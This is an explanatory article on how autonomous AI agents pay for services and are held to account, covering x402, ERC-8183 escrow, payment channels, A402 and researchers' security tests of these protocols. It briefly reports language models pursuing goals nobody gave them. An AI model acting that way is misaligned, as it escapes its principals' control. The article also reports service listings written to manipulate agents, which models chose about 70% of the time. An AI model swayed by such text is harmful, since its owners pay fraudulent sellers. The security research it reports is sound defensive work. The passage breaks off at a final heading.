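# Token economies and micropayments for autonomous AI agents: incentives, staking and accountability to human principals

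## What it means for an AI agent to pay, be paid and be held to account

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions such as buying, selling or hiring with little human input. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents can now pay for data, computing time and one another's services, often in amounts of a few cents or less, without a person approving each payment. Developers, payment companies and economists have proposed several ways of using money to keep these dealings honest: fees that stay locked until someone has checked the work, deposits that an operator forfeits when its agent misbehaves, guarantees that many parties fund together, and tradable tokens whose value depends on a project's success. How well these methods work depends on who gains or loses the money, since the losses from an agent's misconduct fall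 on people and companies.

For example, an AI agent that keeps a shop's records might hire a second agent, run by a small firm, to remove duplicates and correct misspelt addresses in the customer list for 10 dollars. In these markets, the shop's agent is called the requester, the data-cleaning agent is the provider, and whoever judges whether the list came back clean is the evaluator. The provider needs the customer file to do the job, so the shop's agent hands it over. A thief would pay 200 dollars for that file, so the firm can earn 10 dollars if it only does the job, or 210 if it also sells a copy. The harm to the shop and its customers could be much larger than 200 dollars, and nobody has put a price on it.

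### Money that software can hold

A wallet is software that holds the cryptographic keys to an account. A private key signs a payment instruction, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that banks ask for a passport or a company registration before they open an account, whereas anyone who generates a key pair can start signing transactions at once. A program can also generate a key pair and sign transactions this way.

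The payments go onto a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. A payment has settled on-chain once it is on that ledger, and it is then hard to reverse. A card customer can dispute a charge weeks later, but once the 10 dollars have settled, the shop owner can get them back only if the firm agrees to return them.

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, most often USDC, issued by Circle. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Protocol tokens are issued by individual projects, and their prices move with demand. A project may require people to hold its token in order to pay, vote or post a deposit. The difference matters when a token serves as a guarantee, because 10 dollars in USDC should still be worth 10 dollars next week, while a protocol token may not hold its value.

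A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. It can act as an escrow. For example, the requester locks 10 dollars in the contract, which pays the provider if a stated condition holds and otherwise returns the money. Neither side has to trust the other with the money, but both still have to trust the code and whoever reports whether the condition holds.

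The main attraction of token payments for small sums is their lower cost. Xu notes that card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, so the fee on a payment of a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model would be about 300 times the payment. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched its payment standard for agents, Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, put the fee on Coinbase's Base network at 1 cent, which was still ten times the price of the answer. A Circle executive has since put the cost at a fraction of a cent in a Linux Foundation announcement (2026).

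### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the word "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee, a manager or a contractor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of work by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, traces the difficulty of hiring an agent to two conditions that have to occur together: the parties' interests conflict, and the one who pays cannot fully observe what the agent does. A fixed salary would be enough if the parties shared the same interests, and the contract could forbid the bad action if the payer could observe everything.

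The second condition takes two forms. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means the buyer cannot see what the hired party does after the deal. The firm may, for example, keep a copy of the customer list. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means the hired party knows something before the deal that the buyer does not, such as that it may be careless with data. Buyers who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones will not pay extra for care, and careful firms then leave the market.

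Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, work through hidden action with a gold mine. The owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. Hard work produces gold worth 2,000 dollars with probability 2/3 and 500 dollars otherwise, and idling reverses the odds. On a fixed wage the miner idles, so the owner pays the lowest wage possible, which is nothing, and expects

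1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000 dollars.

A bonus of 100 dollars, due only when the miner makes the larger find, is enough to make hard work worthwhile. The owner then expects

2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ 1,433 dollars.

The bonus works because the owner can see the gold, and the gold is evidence of effort. In the data-cleaning case, the requester can count the duplicates left in the list but can't tell from the list whether a copy was sold to a thief. Stronger incentives can make this problem worse. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creativity. A fee per corrected address would similarly reward cleaning the list but not keeping it confidential.

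In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of such relationships into three parts, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this division to AI agents. The principal pays for monitoring, the hired party pays for bonding (guarantees of, or limits on, its own conduct), and a residual loss remains because decisions still differ from what the principal would have chosen. Giving an AI agent wider permissions reduces monitoring but increases the residual loss. On a 10-dollar job, half an hour of the shop owner's attention may cost more than the job itself. This is much of the appeal of a stake, a deposit that its owner puts at risk as a guarantee, and of slashing, the partial or total forfeiture of that deposit after misconduct. They are forms of bonding and could in principle replace some of the monitoring.

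AI agents complicate this further, first by lengthening the chain of delegation. The shop owner delegates to one AI agent, which hires another, which answers to a firm the owner has never heard of. If the data-cleaning agent passes the file to an address-checking service, the owner is three steps away from whoever holds the data. At each step, the party above can see less. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons for this in language models: each agent works from its own limited stretch of text, which the agent that hired it has not read; people can print out a model's parameters without understanding what they compute; and an agent's explanation may be a reconstruction after the fact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that an AI agent takes in material its principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected.

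Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human supervisor can match. Xu goes further, concluding that the smart contract is the only mechanism of enforcement because nobody can shame or imprison an AI agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. This seems true of the software but not of the small firm, which has an owner and probably a bank account. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be liable for what the AI agents do.

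An AI agent is hard to hold to account when nobody can find the human responsible for it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes an agent that trades under an identity with no lasting link to an accountable person or company. Whoever controls the agent can profit from misconduct, abandon the account and return under a new one.

AI agents may also not respond to money at all. Xu holds that machines have no drive of their own and take their goals from outside. Rauba and colleagues, however, point to tests in which language models pursued goals that nobody had given them. If Xu is right, a deposit gives the firm, rather than the agent, an incentive, because the firm then has a reason to repair or replace its agent.

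### From agoric systems to ERC-8183

The idea of programs that trade with one another is older than the web. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek word for marketplace. Owners of storage and processor time would charge the programs that used these resources. Those programs would pass the cost on to the programs they served, perhaps with a royalty added, and the final user would pay the total.

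That paper already describes much of the present difficulty. Reputation systems that work by avoiding bad providers fail when a provider can easily take a new name, so Miller and Drexler expected markets to rely on positive reputations, which newcomers lack. A newcomer could instead post a cash bond, if both sides trusted a third party to hold it and judge the performance. They also knew of no secure way for machines that distrust each other to exchange money over a network without a trusted machine acting as the bank. Blockchains and smart contracts can now move the money and hold the bond, but someone still has to appoint a judge for each job.

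Research continued through the 1990s. The bibliography *Robot Markets* lists Spawn, a "distributed computational economy" from 1992. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999) proposed markets for programs that move from one machine to another. A later attempt at very small payments used Bitcoin but, according to Reppel and colleagues, depended on payment channels that were expensive to open and close.

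Three standards then appeared within ten months. x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, revives a long-unused web code, "402 Payment Required", so that a program can pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed that August for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries of agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks on their work. ERC-8183, a draft that Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) published in February, holds the fee for a job in escrow until an evaluator approves or rejects the result. Gatta and colleagues interpret this sequence as bottom-up standardisation, in which payments came into use first and common rules for identity and escrow followed. Coinbase has since handed x402 to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and Google, and according to the Linux Foundation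 the protocol now supports cards as well as stablecoins.

### Payment, performance and loss

Descriptions of agent commerce often conflate three separate questions: whether the money moved, whether the provider did the work, and who bears the loss if it did not.

Anyone can check on the ledger that 10 dollars moved from one wallet to another, but the entry contains nothing about duplicates or addresses. Registering an agent does not prove that it works as advertised either. The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that cryptography cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities "are functional and non-malicious".

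A program can sometimes check whether the agreed work was done. Xu describes a contract that pays automatically once the provider submits a cryptographic proof that it ran a computation. A program can check only part of the work of cleaning a customer list. It can count exact duplicates, but someone has to decide whether two similar names belong to the same customer. ERC-8183 leaves such decisions to the evaluator, which may be the requester itself.

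If the firm does poor work and the evaluator rejects it, the escrow returns the 10 dollars and the shop is roughly back where it started. But suppose the firm returns a flawless list, the evaluator approves it, and the firm has also sold a copy. The firm did the work and was paid, but the shop and its customers bear a loss that a refund of the fee would not cover, unless a deposit, an insurer or a court shifts it to someone else. The three standards do little about this loss, because x402 handles only payment, the basic ERC-8183 escrow holds only the fee, and Ethereum's text for ERC-8004 places slashing outside its scope.

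### The case for steering agent markets by design

These standards govern dealings between a few parties. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the larger economy that such dealings could form. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. It classifies these economies by origin (whether someone designed them or they simply emerged) and by permeability (how much events inside them affect the human economy, and vice versa). The paper argues that, on the present course, a highly permeable economy will emerge without anyone having designed it.

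Their main worry about that outcome is speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. A similar failure among AI agents could spread to ordinary commerce before anyone could intervene, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They also expect inequality to grow. Preliminary studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and agents that negotiate constantly would apply that advantage far more often.

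Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special agent currency, with which their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. By a test of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, no user should prefer another's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own after the auction. A separate currency would also partly insulate the rest of the economy from fast trading among agents. Their other proposals would direct agents' efforts towards public goals, or pass credit for a result back along the chain of agents that contributed to it. All of these proposals would need credentials, registration and human oversight.

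The paper argues for a market design but does not test it, and it acknowledges several weaknesses. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget. People who have no agent, or want none, are left out of the auction. A completely sealed market would be useless, and no single actor controls how permeable a market is, so insulating one requires many parties to agree. That last problem seems to me the most serious, and it has not eased since the paper appeared. The companies behind x402 have built on dollar stablecoins and payment cards, which tie agents' trade directly to ordinary money. The firm in the example can spend its 10 dollars outside the agent market, and a stolen customer list does harm there too.

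## How an agent pays for a single request

Suppose the data-cleaning agent in the example needs to buy lookups from an online service to check doubtful addresses. The service charges one cent per lookup, and neither the firm nor its agent has used it before. With x402, the agent can buy a lookup without opening an account.

### From request to delivery

A purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent asks the service's web server for an address record.
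2. The server replies with the code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the account that should receive the money. Here the price is 0.01 USDC on Base.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the buyer's balance.
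5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and reports the outcome to the server.
6. The server returns the address record and a receipt.

The whole exchange takes a few seconds, according to Base. No person has to take part. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (Allen, Whiteside and colleagues) describes a toolkit from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that lets the developer decide whether the agent asks a person before it pays.

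The facilitator handles the blockchain for the seller. It cannot divert the money, because the signature fixes the recipient, but it can report that a payment has settled when it has not. Many sellers depend on the same facilitator. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, traced the payments of 263 active merchants on Base and found that a single settlement system handled 195 of them, so a fault in that system would affect most of that market.

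Some sellers begin step 6 without waiting for step 5. Checking a signature takes milliseconds and settlement takes seconds, so a seller can respond faster by preparing or sending the answer while the transfer is pending. Several of the failures researchers have found come from this gap between the signature check and settlement.

### What the signature covers

For a fixed-price purchase, Ling and colleagues write the signed authorisation as

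signature = Sign(recipient, amount, nonce, expiry).

The nonce is a one-time number. The token's contract records each used nonce and rejects any later transfer that repeats it. The signature is also valid for only one token on one blockchain. A dishonest facilitator therefore cannot raise the price, send the cent elsewhere or collect it twice.

The signature does not specify what the cent is for. If the service also sells company-ownership records at one cent, an authorisation signed for an address is equally valid for an ownership record. x402 relies on the seller's software to compare the two requests. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's official toolkits in four programming languages and found that none compared them correctly. In 100 trials against a test merchant, a payment for one item obtained another of the same price every time.

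The seller still receives its cent, but the harm grows when two items have the same price and different rules, for example when one has sold out or is open only to approved customers. In June 2026, 331 of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's public directory offered groups of items at the same price. These sellers could have the problem, but Ling and colleagues did not test whether each one did.

The proposed fix adds a hash of the request to the signed data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes, so a payment signed for an address record would fail for any other request.

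The signature also doesn't specify who may submit the transfer. ERC-3009, the Ethereum standard behind these authorisations, offers a version that only the recipient can submit, and recommends it when someone else handles the authorisation. x402 uses the version that anyone can submit, so that any facilitator can process the payment. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, demonstrated an attack on this design on Base's public test network. An outsider who had seen the authorisation submitted it before the facilitator did. The money went to the seller as intended, but the facilitator's attempt then failed because the nonce had been used, so the server refused the request and the buyer received nothing for the payment. Naming the permitted facilitator in the signed data, and having the contract check it, would prevent this.

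### What a one-cent purchase costs

Card fees are too high for a one-cent sale. Xu puts them at about 30 cents per payment, thirty times the price of the lookup. Stripe's *MPP*, a guide to the Machine Payments Protocol that Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, lists a minimum of 50 cents for card payments by agents and 0.01 USDC for stablecoin payments.

A direct transfer is cheaper, but the fee can still equal the price of the request. Li, Wang and Wang put the fee on networks such as Base at about a cent, the same as Coinbase's 2025 figure, while the Circle executive's estimate was a fraction of a cent. Fees are far higher on Ethereum's main network, where Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, calculate 94 cents per transfer at the network prices they assume. Someone other than the buyer may pay the fee. Stripe, for example, offers to cover it for payments on Tempo.

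A payment channel avoids most of these fees. The agent locks a dollar on the blockchain in an account that it controls jointly with the service. After one lookup, both sign a statement that 99 cents belong to the agent and 1 cent to the service. After a second lookup, they sign a new statement for 98 cents and 2 cents. These statements stay off the blockchain until one party closes the channel by submitting the latest. If it submits an old statement instead, the other party has a fixed period to submit a newer one. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* describes a similar arrangement called a session, in which the agent makes a deposit and then signs vouchers for amounts as small as a hundredth of a cent.

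The cost of a channel comes from opening and closing it, which in the A402 figures takes about 3.6 times as much computation on the blockchain as one direct transfer. A channel is therefore cheaper than direct transfers from the fourth purchase onwards, whatever the network charges for computation.

Sellers can also collect many small debts in one payment. Allen and colleagues proposed a "deferred" form of x402 in which the agent signs a commitment for each request and the seller charges the total later, by card, bank account or stablecoin. Cloudflare already tried something similar, letting websites charge the programs that copy their pages, with a single charge at the end of each day. The delay leaves time for disputes, but the seller gives credit in the meantime.

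| Way of paying | Cost on top of a one-cent purchase |
|---|---|
| Single card payment | About 30 cents plus a percentage, where the processor accepts it at all |
| One card charge for 100 purchases | About 0.3 cents each, plus a percentage |
| Direct transfer on Base | About a cent or less |
| Direct transfer on Ethereum's main network | About 94 cents |
| Channel on Ethereum's main network, 100 purchases | About 3.4 cents each |
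| Channel on a network that charges one cent per transfer, 100 purchases | About 0.04 cents each |

The last row is an estimate that scales the A402 figures down to Base's prices. Channels and batches help only an agent that returns to the same seller. For a single lookup from a new seller, a direct stablecoin transfer is the only method in the table whose fee is not many times the lookup's price.

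### Who can reverse a payment, and who knows the payer

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) uses the same exchange as x402. The server answers the first request with a 402 reply that states its terms, and the agent sends a second request with proof of payment. Agents can pay with stablecoins, by card or over Lightning, a network of Bitcoin payment channels. The payment method largely determines who can reverse a payment and who knows the payer's identity.

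When a buyer pays with a stablecoin, the seller may learn only the buyer's wallet address. Ling and colleagues note that the x402 project describes its fixed-price payments as irreversible and leaves refunds to the seller. MPP lets sellers send refunds, and its sessions automatically return any unused deposit. Neither feature lets a buyer recover money spent on a useless lookup.

Card payments through MPP normally keep the card provider's fraud checks and dispute procedures. Visa's specification for these payments replaces the card number with a tokenised credential. The seller does not need to know who the cardholder is, but the bank that issued the card knows, and the cardholder can dispute the charge with it. Sellers who use MPP through Stripe are also identifiable, because they need a Stripe account to receive their earnings, including what agents paid in stablecoins.

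Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June with more than 30 partners, including Coinbase, Stripe and Tempo. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard built the tool on x402, and that the two parties to a payment can agree to use a credit card, a debit card or a stablecoin. A buyer therefore can no longer tell from the protocol's name whether it can get its money back. MPP's comparison is out of date in describing x402 as limited to blockchains.

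PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* lists credentials, controls and guaranteed settlement among the features Mastercard promises for all these types of payment. Guaranteed settlement mainly protects the seller, who can count on being paid. It leaves open whether a buyer can recover money from a seller who delivered nothing. The credentials could matter more for accountability if they tie an agent that pays in stablecoins to a person or company that Mastercard or a bank has checked.

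A one-cent payment isn't worth disputing, but the right to reverse payments becomes valuable when an agent has made 5,000 bad purchases overnight. If the agent paid by card, its owner can at least call the card issuer.

### Service without payment

Li, Wang and Wang ran more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, partly on simulated blockchains on their own computer and partly on Base's test network. One series of tests examined sellers who deliver before a payment is final. A new transaction can still disappear if the network replaces its most recent blocks, though each further block makes this less likely. If the payment disappears, the seller cannot take back an answer it has already sent.

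With an honest facilitator, at most 5.18% of requests received service without a lasting payment. That figure largely reflects the 5% chance of reversal the researchers had set in the configuration that produced it. They saw no natural reversals on Base's test network. The experiment shows that a seller who delivers early takes on the blockchain's risk of reversal, but it does not measure that risk on Base. When the facilitator falsely reported success, the share rose to 100%.

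Waiting for more blocks reduces the risk but slows the purchase. In the same model, with a block every two seconds, the median wait was 6 seconds for three blocks and 25 seconds for twelve. Li, Wang and Wang recommend at least three blocks for purchases under 1 dollar and twelve for those above 10 dollars. For a one-cent lookup, many sellers might reasonably accept the risk and answer immediately.

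A more serious failure came from servers that did not record which payments they had already accepted. The blockchain moves the money only once per authorisation, but a web server can still answer several requests that carry the same authorisation. In the worst round, one public test server fulfilled 248 of 1,000 simultaneous requests in return for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. When the researchers made their own server record each payment before delivering, the duplicates disappeared.

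Ling and colleagues tested the same weakness with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator on Base and a merchant they had set up. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds. The merchant delivered twice for one payment in 6% of the rounds, and never more than twice. The 248 deliveries therefore reflect one carelessly built server more than x402 in general, although the standard did not require sellers or facilitators to prevent either result.

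Ordinary web software can also give away paid content. Many websites cache recent pages, which means they keep copies so that they can answer faster. When Li, Wang and Wang put nginx, a common caching program, in front of a paid service and turned on caching, all 1,000 unpaid requests received a copy of an answer that someone else had bought. Adding an instruction not to store paid answers reduced that number to zero. None of the three toolkits they audited added this instruction automatically.

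### When the price depends on the work

The cost of an answer from a language model depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. x402 has a variant for this called "upto", where the buyer signs a maximum and the seller collects the actual cost afterwards. The facilitator first checks that the buyer's allowance is large enough but does not reserve any of it, so several requests can pass the check against the same money.

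Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests, sharing an allowance of one cent, to an AI service running on Thirdweb's software. The service answered all 50, delivering about 4.7 cents' worth of text, but collected only about a tenth of a cent. In another test, the default settings let the service accept requests faster than it could settle payments, so it answered 50 requests but collected payment for only 5. Few sellers were exposed to the shared-allowance problem in June 2026, when under 1% of the separate services in Coinbase's directory used this variant.

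The researchers suggest holding back the answer until the payment settles, or locking the maximum payment in escrow before work starts. They also suggest that sellers refuse requests they cannot bill. They combined several defences for AI services, including payment at intervals during a long answer and a cap on length, and none of 500 attempted attacks succeeded. The defences added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request.

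Hidden reasoning creates a pricing problem that better software cannot remove. Many models generate text that the buyer never sees before they give their visible answer, and the model's provider charges the seller for it. Suppose the seller sets its price P from the visible answer alone. Producing that answer might cost as little as C_min or as much as C_max, depending on how much hidden text the model generates. A buyer with a cheap request overpays by a factor of P/C_min. A buyer who provokes long hidden reasoning costs the seller C_max/P times what it receives. Multiplying the two gives

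(P/C_min) × (C_max/P) = C_max/C_min,

which does not depend on the price. If the cost ranges from 1 to 9 cents, the product is always 9, so at least one of the factors must be 3 or more. A price of 3 cents makes both exactly 3. A higher price is worse for honest buyers and a lower one is worse for the seller.

The result holds only for prices that ignore hidden text. The seller could charge for that text too, but the buyer would then have to trust the seller's count.

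### Payment without service

A seller can avoid unpaid work by collecting payment before starting, but this shifts the risk to the buyer. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show this with tests from October 2026. They ran x402's reference software on a local blockchain and deliberately made settlement or delivery fail in a handful of cases.

| Arrangement | Work done but not paid for | Payment accepted for the wrong item | Buyer paid, service failed |
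|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Payment first | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Payment first, signature tied to the request | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

In the default arrangement, the server did the work before payment. When the payment failed, it withheld its answer, so the buyer got nothing and the seller's effort was wasted. Requiring payment first protected the seller, but the buyer then paid even when the service failed. Retrying did not help. Tying the signature to the request prevented payments for the wrong item but did not help buyers whose service had failed.

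These cases are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and Sun and colleagues chose them to expose weaknesses. But they show that changing whether payment or work comes first moves the loss from one party to the other. The buyer can probably bear the loss on a one-cent lookup, but the parties may want to use escrow for the 10-dollar cleaning job.

### Choosing the wrong seller

An agent can also make a valid payment to a seller it should have avoided. Coinbase runs a directory called Bazaar, where agents search for paid services and sellers write their own descriptions. Li, Wang and Wang built an imitation of it from a public catalogue. Their search program gave a language model ten candidates for each request, and the model picked one.

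The researchers then added a listing written to appeal to the model. MiniMax-M2.7 chose it in 71.8% of its decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4% and Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8%. A seller could get a similar result by posting several ordinary-looking listings under different names. One such listing attracted 27.5% of choices on average, and five attracted 60.2% in total. The effect was weaker in crowded categories, such as cryptocurrency data, than in sparse ones, such as weather data.

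These are older models and an imitation of the directory, so the exact percentages may not apply to agents now in use. A listing that describes its service well ought to win customers, but a fraudulent seller can write the same description as an honest one, and the agent has little else to go on. Li, Wang and Wang propose that directories check descriptions, limit repeated registrations and prevent one provider from filling the shortlist. Preventing one provider from filling the shortlist may be hard, since a single web domain accounted for 77.5% of the 13,760 entries in an April 2026 snapshot of the live registry.

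### Which flaws have been fixed

Ling and colleagues reported their findings on x402's software to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li, Wang and Wang also reported problems to Coinbase. The repairs on record are partial:

- **Duplicate deliveries.** In March 2026 the x402 project added a temporary record of pending payments on the Solana blockchain, which lasts 120 seconds. Ling and colleagues recommended extending the idea to Base and similar networks.
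- **Faulty signatures.** In February 2026 Coinbase fixed errors in its wallet toolkit that produced invalid signatures when an agent signed several payments at once.
- **Transfers submitted by outsiders.** A newer contract for variable-price payments accepts only the facilitator that the buyer named. The corresponding fixed-price contract still accepted anyone when Li, Wang and Wang tested it.
- **Payments for the wrong item.** The reference software still allowed this in the October tests by Sun and colleagues.

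The second version of the x402 specification also distinguishes payment after a check, payment in advance and escrow, so a seller can state which it uses. Sellers can avoid most of the losses described here without a change to the standard if their servers settle before delivering, record every accepted payment, compare each payment with the request and forbid stored copies. MPP advertises built-in protection against repeated and altered requests, but those tests covered x402 and do not show how well MPP's protections work.

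### Tying payment to delivery

None of these repairs helps a buyer who pays first and receives nothing, and neither does an ordinary payment channel. If the agent signs the new balance before the lookup, the service can keep the cent and send no answer. If the service answers first, the agent can refuse to sign. A402 is a design for a channel in which the service cannot collect the money without delivering the answer.

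It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running inside. The address-checking service runs its lookup program in one such environment, and the agent uses another, called the vault, to manage its side of the channel.

When the agent requests an address, the vault sets aside one cent in the channel and forwards the request. The service's protected program looks up the address and chooses a secret random number, t. It encrypts the answer with t and sends the encrypted answer to the vault with a pre-signature, an incomplete signature that only t can complete. The vault can verify that t would complete the signature, but it cannot yet read the answer. The vault then signs a payment that depends on t.

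To collect the cent, the service has to reveal t. Normally it sends t straight to the vault, which decrypts the answer and updates the balance. If the vault stops responding, the service can complete the signature itself and use it to close the channel on the blockchain. In the type of signature that A402 uses, the completed signature s is the pre-signature p plus the secret:

s = p + t, so t = s − p.

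The vault already has p, and s is now public, so it can calculate t by subtraction and read the answer.

Enforcing this on the blockchain would not be worthwhile for a single cent. Li and colleagues put the cost of such a forced closure at 4.67 dollars on Ethereum's main network. It uses about five times as much computation as a direct transfer, so it might cost around five cents on a network like Base. The service would therefore wait until it had built up a larger balance. In an ordinary channel, whoever goes first risks only the price of one request and can stop dealing with a cheat. A402 therefore seems more useful for requests that cost dollars, or against a seller that cheats each of many buyers once.

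The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second and took about a third of a second for each. Li and colleagues simulated the service with a fixed delay of 200 milliseconds and ran everything on one large server, so the tests give little indication of how fast a real AI model would run under this protection. The comparison with x402 favours A402 because it uses the fees and speeds of Ethereum's main network, Bitcoin and Solana but leaves out Base, where most x402 payments take place.

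A402's guarantee also depends on the hardware. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can extract secrets from the protected environment, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The same hardware could in principle stop the data-cleaning firm from copying the shop's customer list, as long as the approved program never releases it, but the prototype does not include this protection.

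Even with perfect hardware, the proof covers only which program ran. Sun and colleagues point out about A402 that someone must separately define what the buyer needs and check that the result meets it. If the service's database is out of date, its program will run exactly as approved and return the wrong address, and the service will still be paid the cent.

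## What transaction records show about agents' spending

Every x402 payment that settles on a blockchain leaves a public record of the paying account, receiving account, amount and time. Analysts have used these records to estimate how much AI agents spend. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September 2026. TRM Labs, another analytics company, found 198.9 million payments worth 52.7 million dollars on Base, Solana and Polygon. But *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for TRM, concludes that most of this money did not come from AI agents and that much of it was not commerce.

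### How analysts recognise an x402 payment

Blockchain records don't label x402 payments, because only the signed USDC transfer reaches Base. The USDC contract records an AuthorizationUsed event for each signed transfer, but software unrelated to x402 also uses such transfers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counts all of them as x402 payments, so its total is an upper limit.

Analysts can narrow the count by including only transfers that a known facilitator submitted. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several counting rules on Base transfers from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

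| Rule | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever submitted a signed transfer | Not given | 42.3 billion dollars |
| All signed transfers | 140.3 million | 772 million dollars |
| Signed transfers submitted by one of 30 known facilitators | 136.7 million | 44.1 million dollars |

The facilitator check removes under 3% of signed transfers but 94% of the money. Most of that money moved in a few large transfers. The 0.04% of signed transfers that exceeded 1,000 dollars carried 89% of the value. The 42.3 billion dollars in the first row include trading and treasury business unrelated to x402.

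Solana has no equivalent event, so Ling and colleagues counted every USDC transfer there for which a known facilitator had paid the network fee. TRM also started from known facilitators. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that Chainalysis studied x402 because the protocol was built for commerce between agents, but does not explain how the company identified x402 payments or whether it excluded any.

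### Why the totals differ

Several other companies have published totals. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports Coinbase's figures up to late April 2026, and OpenZeppelin (2026) reports figures from the trading firm Keyrock. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* excludes tests and wash trades, in which one party is on both sides of the payment.

| Count | Networks and period | Payments (millions) | Value (millions of dollars) | Average payment |
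|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, for TRM | Base, Solana, Polygon; from May 2025 to the September 2026 report | 198.9 | 52.7 | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base; September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 | 44.1 | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana; same period | 49.5 | 9.0 | 18 cents |
| Chainalysis, reported by Ishtiaque | Base; to September 2026 | 138.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Coinbase, reported by Daodu | x402; to late April 2026 | 165 | About 50 | 30 cents |
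| Keyrock, reported by OpenZeppelin | Agents' blockchain payments; May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 | 73 | 41 cents |
| Visa | x402, without tests and wash trades; May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 | 15.0 | 14 cents |

Chainalysis probably uses a narrower counting rule than Ling and colleagues, although their totals are similar. Ling and colleagues recorded about 145,500 payments a day in the first half of 2026. At that pace, their Base count for 23 June would have grown by another 14 million by the end of September, but the Chainalysis count for the end of September is only about 2 million above the June figure.

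The dollar totals also conflict. Ling and colleagues counted $53.2 million on Base and Solana by June, slightly more than TRM counted on three networks over a longer period. Different lists of facilitators could explain this. Keyrock's total is higher still, although its count stopped in April.

Figures are safer to compare when one analyst applies different rules to the same payments. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* describes such a comparison by Noah Levine of the venture capital firm a16z. An earlier report had put agents' payments over a 30-day period at 24 million dollars. The data company Allium measured about 3 million for the same period, or 1.6 million without wash trades. Wash trades therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 24 million and 1.6 million.

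### The average payment and the typical one

The 198.9 million payments in TRM's data total $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each. Hodge gives no median, but Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments on Base were for less than 10 cents, so the median there must also be below 10 cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) adds that the most common range was 1 to 10 cents.

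A few larger payments pull the average up. For example, 99 payments of 3 cents and one of 23 dollars average 26 cents. Most payments are micropayments, but they make up little of the total value. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* cites an earlier Chainalysis report, which found that payments above 1 dollar made up 95% of the value.

The average payment has also fallen, from tens of cents in late 2025 to about 4 cents in the week of 17 August 2026, according to Cryptopolitan. Payments on four networks totalled about $368,000 that week, compared with just over $10 million in the record week of November 2025.

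### Payments that stay with one operator

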